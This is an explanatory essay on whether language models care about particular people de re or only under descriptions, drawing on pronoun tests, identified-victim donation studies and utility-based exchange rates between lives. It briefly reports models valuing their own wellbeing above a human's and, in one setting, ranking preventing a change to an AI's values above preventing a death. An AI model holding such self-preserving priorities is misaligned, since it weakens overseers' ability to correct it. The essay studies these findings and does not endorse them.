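Kamath and Bradford's *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (2023) was an early test of whether a language model could tell de re from de dicto readings. The experiment used pronouns to test RoBERTa, a model released in 2019. If Mary believes that a dentist is singing, there may be no real dentist, so someone who adds "I met her" probably means Mary. If Mary sees a dentist singing, the dentist exists, and "her" could mean either of them. The phrase "that dentist" should also refer to a real person,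 even after "believes".

They generated 345,600 sentences of this kind and gave each one three different endings, for more than a million tests. In each test, they measured how much more strongly the model connected the pronoun with the named person (Mary in half the sentences, John in the other half) than with the other person mentioned, such as the dentist.

| Kind of sentence | Typical lead for Mary or John |
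|---|---|
| Mary believes that a dentist is singing | 6.7 |
| Mary believes that that dentist is singing | 4.1 |
| Mary sees a dentist singing | 2.6 |
| Mary sees that dentist singing | −0.6 |

The model responded to both clues in the right direction. But if it had combined them correctly, changing "sees" to "believes" would have made much less difference with "that dentist" than with "a dentist", since that dentist exists either way. Instead, the change raised the lead by 4.7 points with "that dentist" and 4.1 with "a dentist", and the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. Kamath and Bradford concluded that RoBERTa had missed how the verb and the article interact. They tested only one model on narrow sentence patterns, and much larger models have since appeared, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

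Human readers also treat the two readings differently. In *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, Zhang and Davidson describe an earlier experiment of theirs about Julie, who is judging a poetry competition. She expects a certain poem to win and thinks Nicole wrote it, but Elizabeth did. Almost everyone accepted the de dicto report that Julie believes Nicole's poem will win, but participants disagreed about the de re report that Julie believes Elizabeth's poem will win. Each participant judged two de re reports of this kind. About 40 per cent accepted both, another 40 per cent rejected one, and 20 per cent rejected both.

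A model trained on human judgements would therefore learn from people who disagree about when a de re description of someone's mind is true. Even if the model judged such sentences perfectly, that would show only that it understood what other people wanted or believed.

### The victim and a victim

Studies of charitable giving come closer to measuring care, because they test whether people give more to an identified person than to an anonymous one. But identifying someone usually also tells the donor something about them. A donor who sees a photograph of a seven-year-old may be responding to her age or her face rather than to the fact that she is a particular child.

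Small and Loewenstein (2003) separated these in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They gave students $10 each, then took it back from half of them, chosen at random. Each student who kept the money could give some to a student who had lost theirs. Some givers drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. The numbers contained no information about the recipients. Students gave an average of $3.42 when the draw had already fixed the recipient and $2.12 when it had not.

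They repeated the comparison outside the laboratory with 234 people, who could give up to $5 towards a house for one of several needy families. Everyone read the same descriptions of the families. People who were told that the charity had already chosen a family, but not which one, gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 from people who were told that it would choose later.

So people can respond to the fact that there is already a particular person to help, even when they know nothing about that person. This doesn't amount to attachment. Nobody offered the students a different recipient after the draw, and many might have accepted a new number without feeling any loss.

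Language models also often favour identified victims. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 models a hypothetical $5 and described either one child with a name, an age and a story, or statistics about people in similar need. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the effect that one analysis found in human studies of single victims. However, a large later replication found no effect in people making hypothetical donations.

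The models differed greatly. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the identified child and $3.18 to the statistical victims, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the child and $3.95 to the statistical victims. Raiyan also compared LLaMA 3 70B before and after training to follow instructions. The effect rose from 0.47 to 1.38 standard deviations, which he takes as evidence that such training amplifies it. But the gap in dollars grew only from 86 to 99 cents, and the standardized effect rose mostly because the trained model's answers varied less.

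Another of his experiments bears more directly on de re care. He began with "a person in need" and added one detail at a time. Adding an age raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding a gender, a name and a home town then lowered it, to $3.27 for "Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali". A full story raised it again to $3.62. The name and town did the most to single out one girl, but they did not lead the models to give more, and the models seem to have responded to the story instead.

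Instructions about how to reason also changed the effect. Asking models to think step by step increased it from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, while asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it. A preference that depends this much on instructions is poor evidence of a real attachment, although a strong enough reason could override a real attachment too.

A model that favours a named person in a prompt therefore doesn't necessarily care about that person de re. If the experimenters had told Rokia's story about another girl, the models would probably have given that girl as much, because the story works as a detailed description that benefits whoever fits it. A better test would let a model commit to helping one child, then check whether it treated a switch to an equally needy child with an equally detailed story as a loss.

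### Exchange rates between lives

Other researchers have asked how models weigh some people against others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented models with pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and then looked for utilities, or numerical values, that would best predict the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and Φ turns the standardized difference into a probability:

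P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, for each group. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of numbers at which they have equal utility. If both groups have the same a, the rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values. With a = 1 and d = 2.3, for example, about ten lives in the group with the lower b have the same utility as one in the other.

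By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a follow-up by the pseudonymous Arctotherium using a similar method, cites a rate of roughly 20 to one between Nigerian and American lives for the same model. Mazeika and colleagues also compared years of healthy life for particular individuals. GPT-4o ranked the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai highest and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

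These rates depend heavily on a, which measures how much numbers matter to the model. If a is 0.5 and the difference in b is still 2.3, the rate rises from 10 to about 100. A model that hardly distinguishes one life from eight can therefore appear to have an enormous bias. This concern is realistic, since Raiyan found that when victims had full stories, models gave practically the same amount to one child as to a group of eight. One of the rates for individuals in *Utility Engineering* was 6.4 × 10²¹, far more people than have ever lived. A rate that large probably reflects the shape of the curve more than any trade the model would make.

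The wording of the question matters too. When a critic rephrased it, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. In reply, a defender of the research accepted that models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of context more systematically. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings were very similar across these five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. A shift of that size would not remove a preference of ten to one. For a tenth of the pairs, the largest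 rate was about 22 or more times the smallest, averaged across the models.

Priorities sometimes reversed when the task changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. With no writing task, it ranked preventing the death higher in all six. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate changes in what a model prefers from changes in what it thinks the user expects, but either would make a rate measured in one setting a poor guide to how the model acts in others.

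Consistent answers do not settle whether a model has particular people in mind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Yet it also reports a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not work harder for those it ranks highest.

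Exchange rates between lives in different countries also measure care under descriptions rather than attachment. Any resident can fit the description "a life in Japan", so an unequal rate is compatible with treating everyone within a country as replaceable. A willingness to trade doesn't rule out de re care either, as the example of the mother and the city showed.

Named individuals seem more promising, but a model that places a high value on Yousafzai might be valuing whoever fits the description it has learned of her. Luke's mistake suggests a test. Experimenters could give a model a fictional case in which another woman did everything a famous campaigner was credited with. If the model's special concern moved to the other woman, it had been following a description. If it stayed with the campaigner, that would be better evidence of concern for her, although the model might just have learned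 to favour her name.

### What a written aim can ask for

Developers can write down what they want a system to care about and use the document in training. Suppose the document lists "the people it talks to" and "humanity as a whole". The first phrase might mean everyone who has ever talked to the system, including those who have left, or whoever is talking to it now. The second is no clearer than Yudkowsky and Soares's "humanity in particular". Neither phrase specifies whether the system should count the replacement of these people by others as a loss.

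Lawmakers have had trouble with the same ambiguity. Zhang and Davidson describe a legal study of the case against Enron's auditor, whose employees destroyed documents before investigators had formally demanded them. One law forbade persuading others to destroy documents with intent to keep them from "an official proceeding". On the de re reading, the law required the auditor to have a particular proceeding in mind. On the de dicto reading, it was enough to want to frustrate whatever proceeding might come. According to the study, judges relied too heavily on the de re reading, and the other reading could have led to a different result.

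A document for an AI system could avoid some of this by stating how the system should answer the substitution test. It could say that replacing anyone is a loss, even someone the system has never heard of or someone who changes beyond recognition. It could also say whether a promise to humanity includes future generations.

Training on written answers can change how a model answers new questions. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens, recorded its preferences and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match them. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent. Developers could use the same method to teach a model that replacing someone is a loss, but they would still have to check whether it acted in line with its answers.

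No document could name all eight billion people, and a list of them would be out of date within a second because another baby would have been born. A document would have to use a general phrase such as "each person" instead, and the system would still need a way to find those people and recognize them again.
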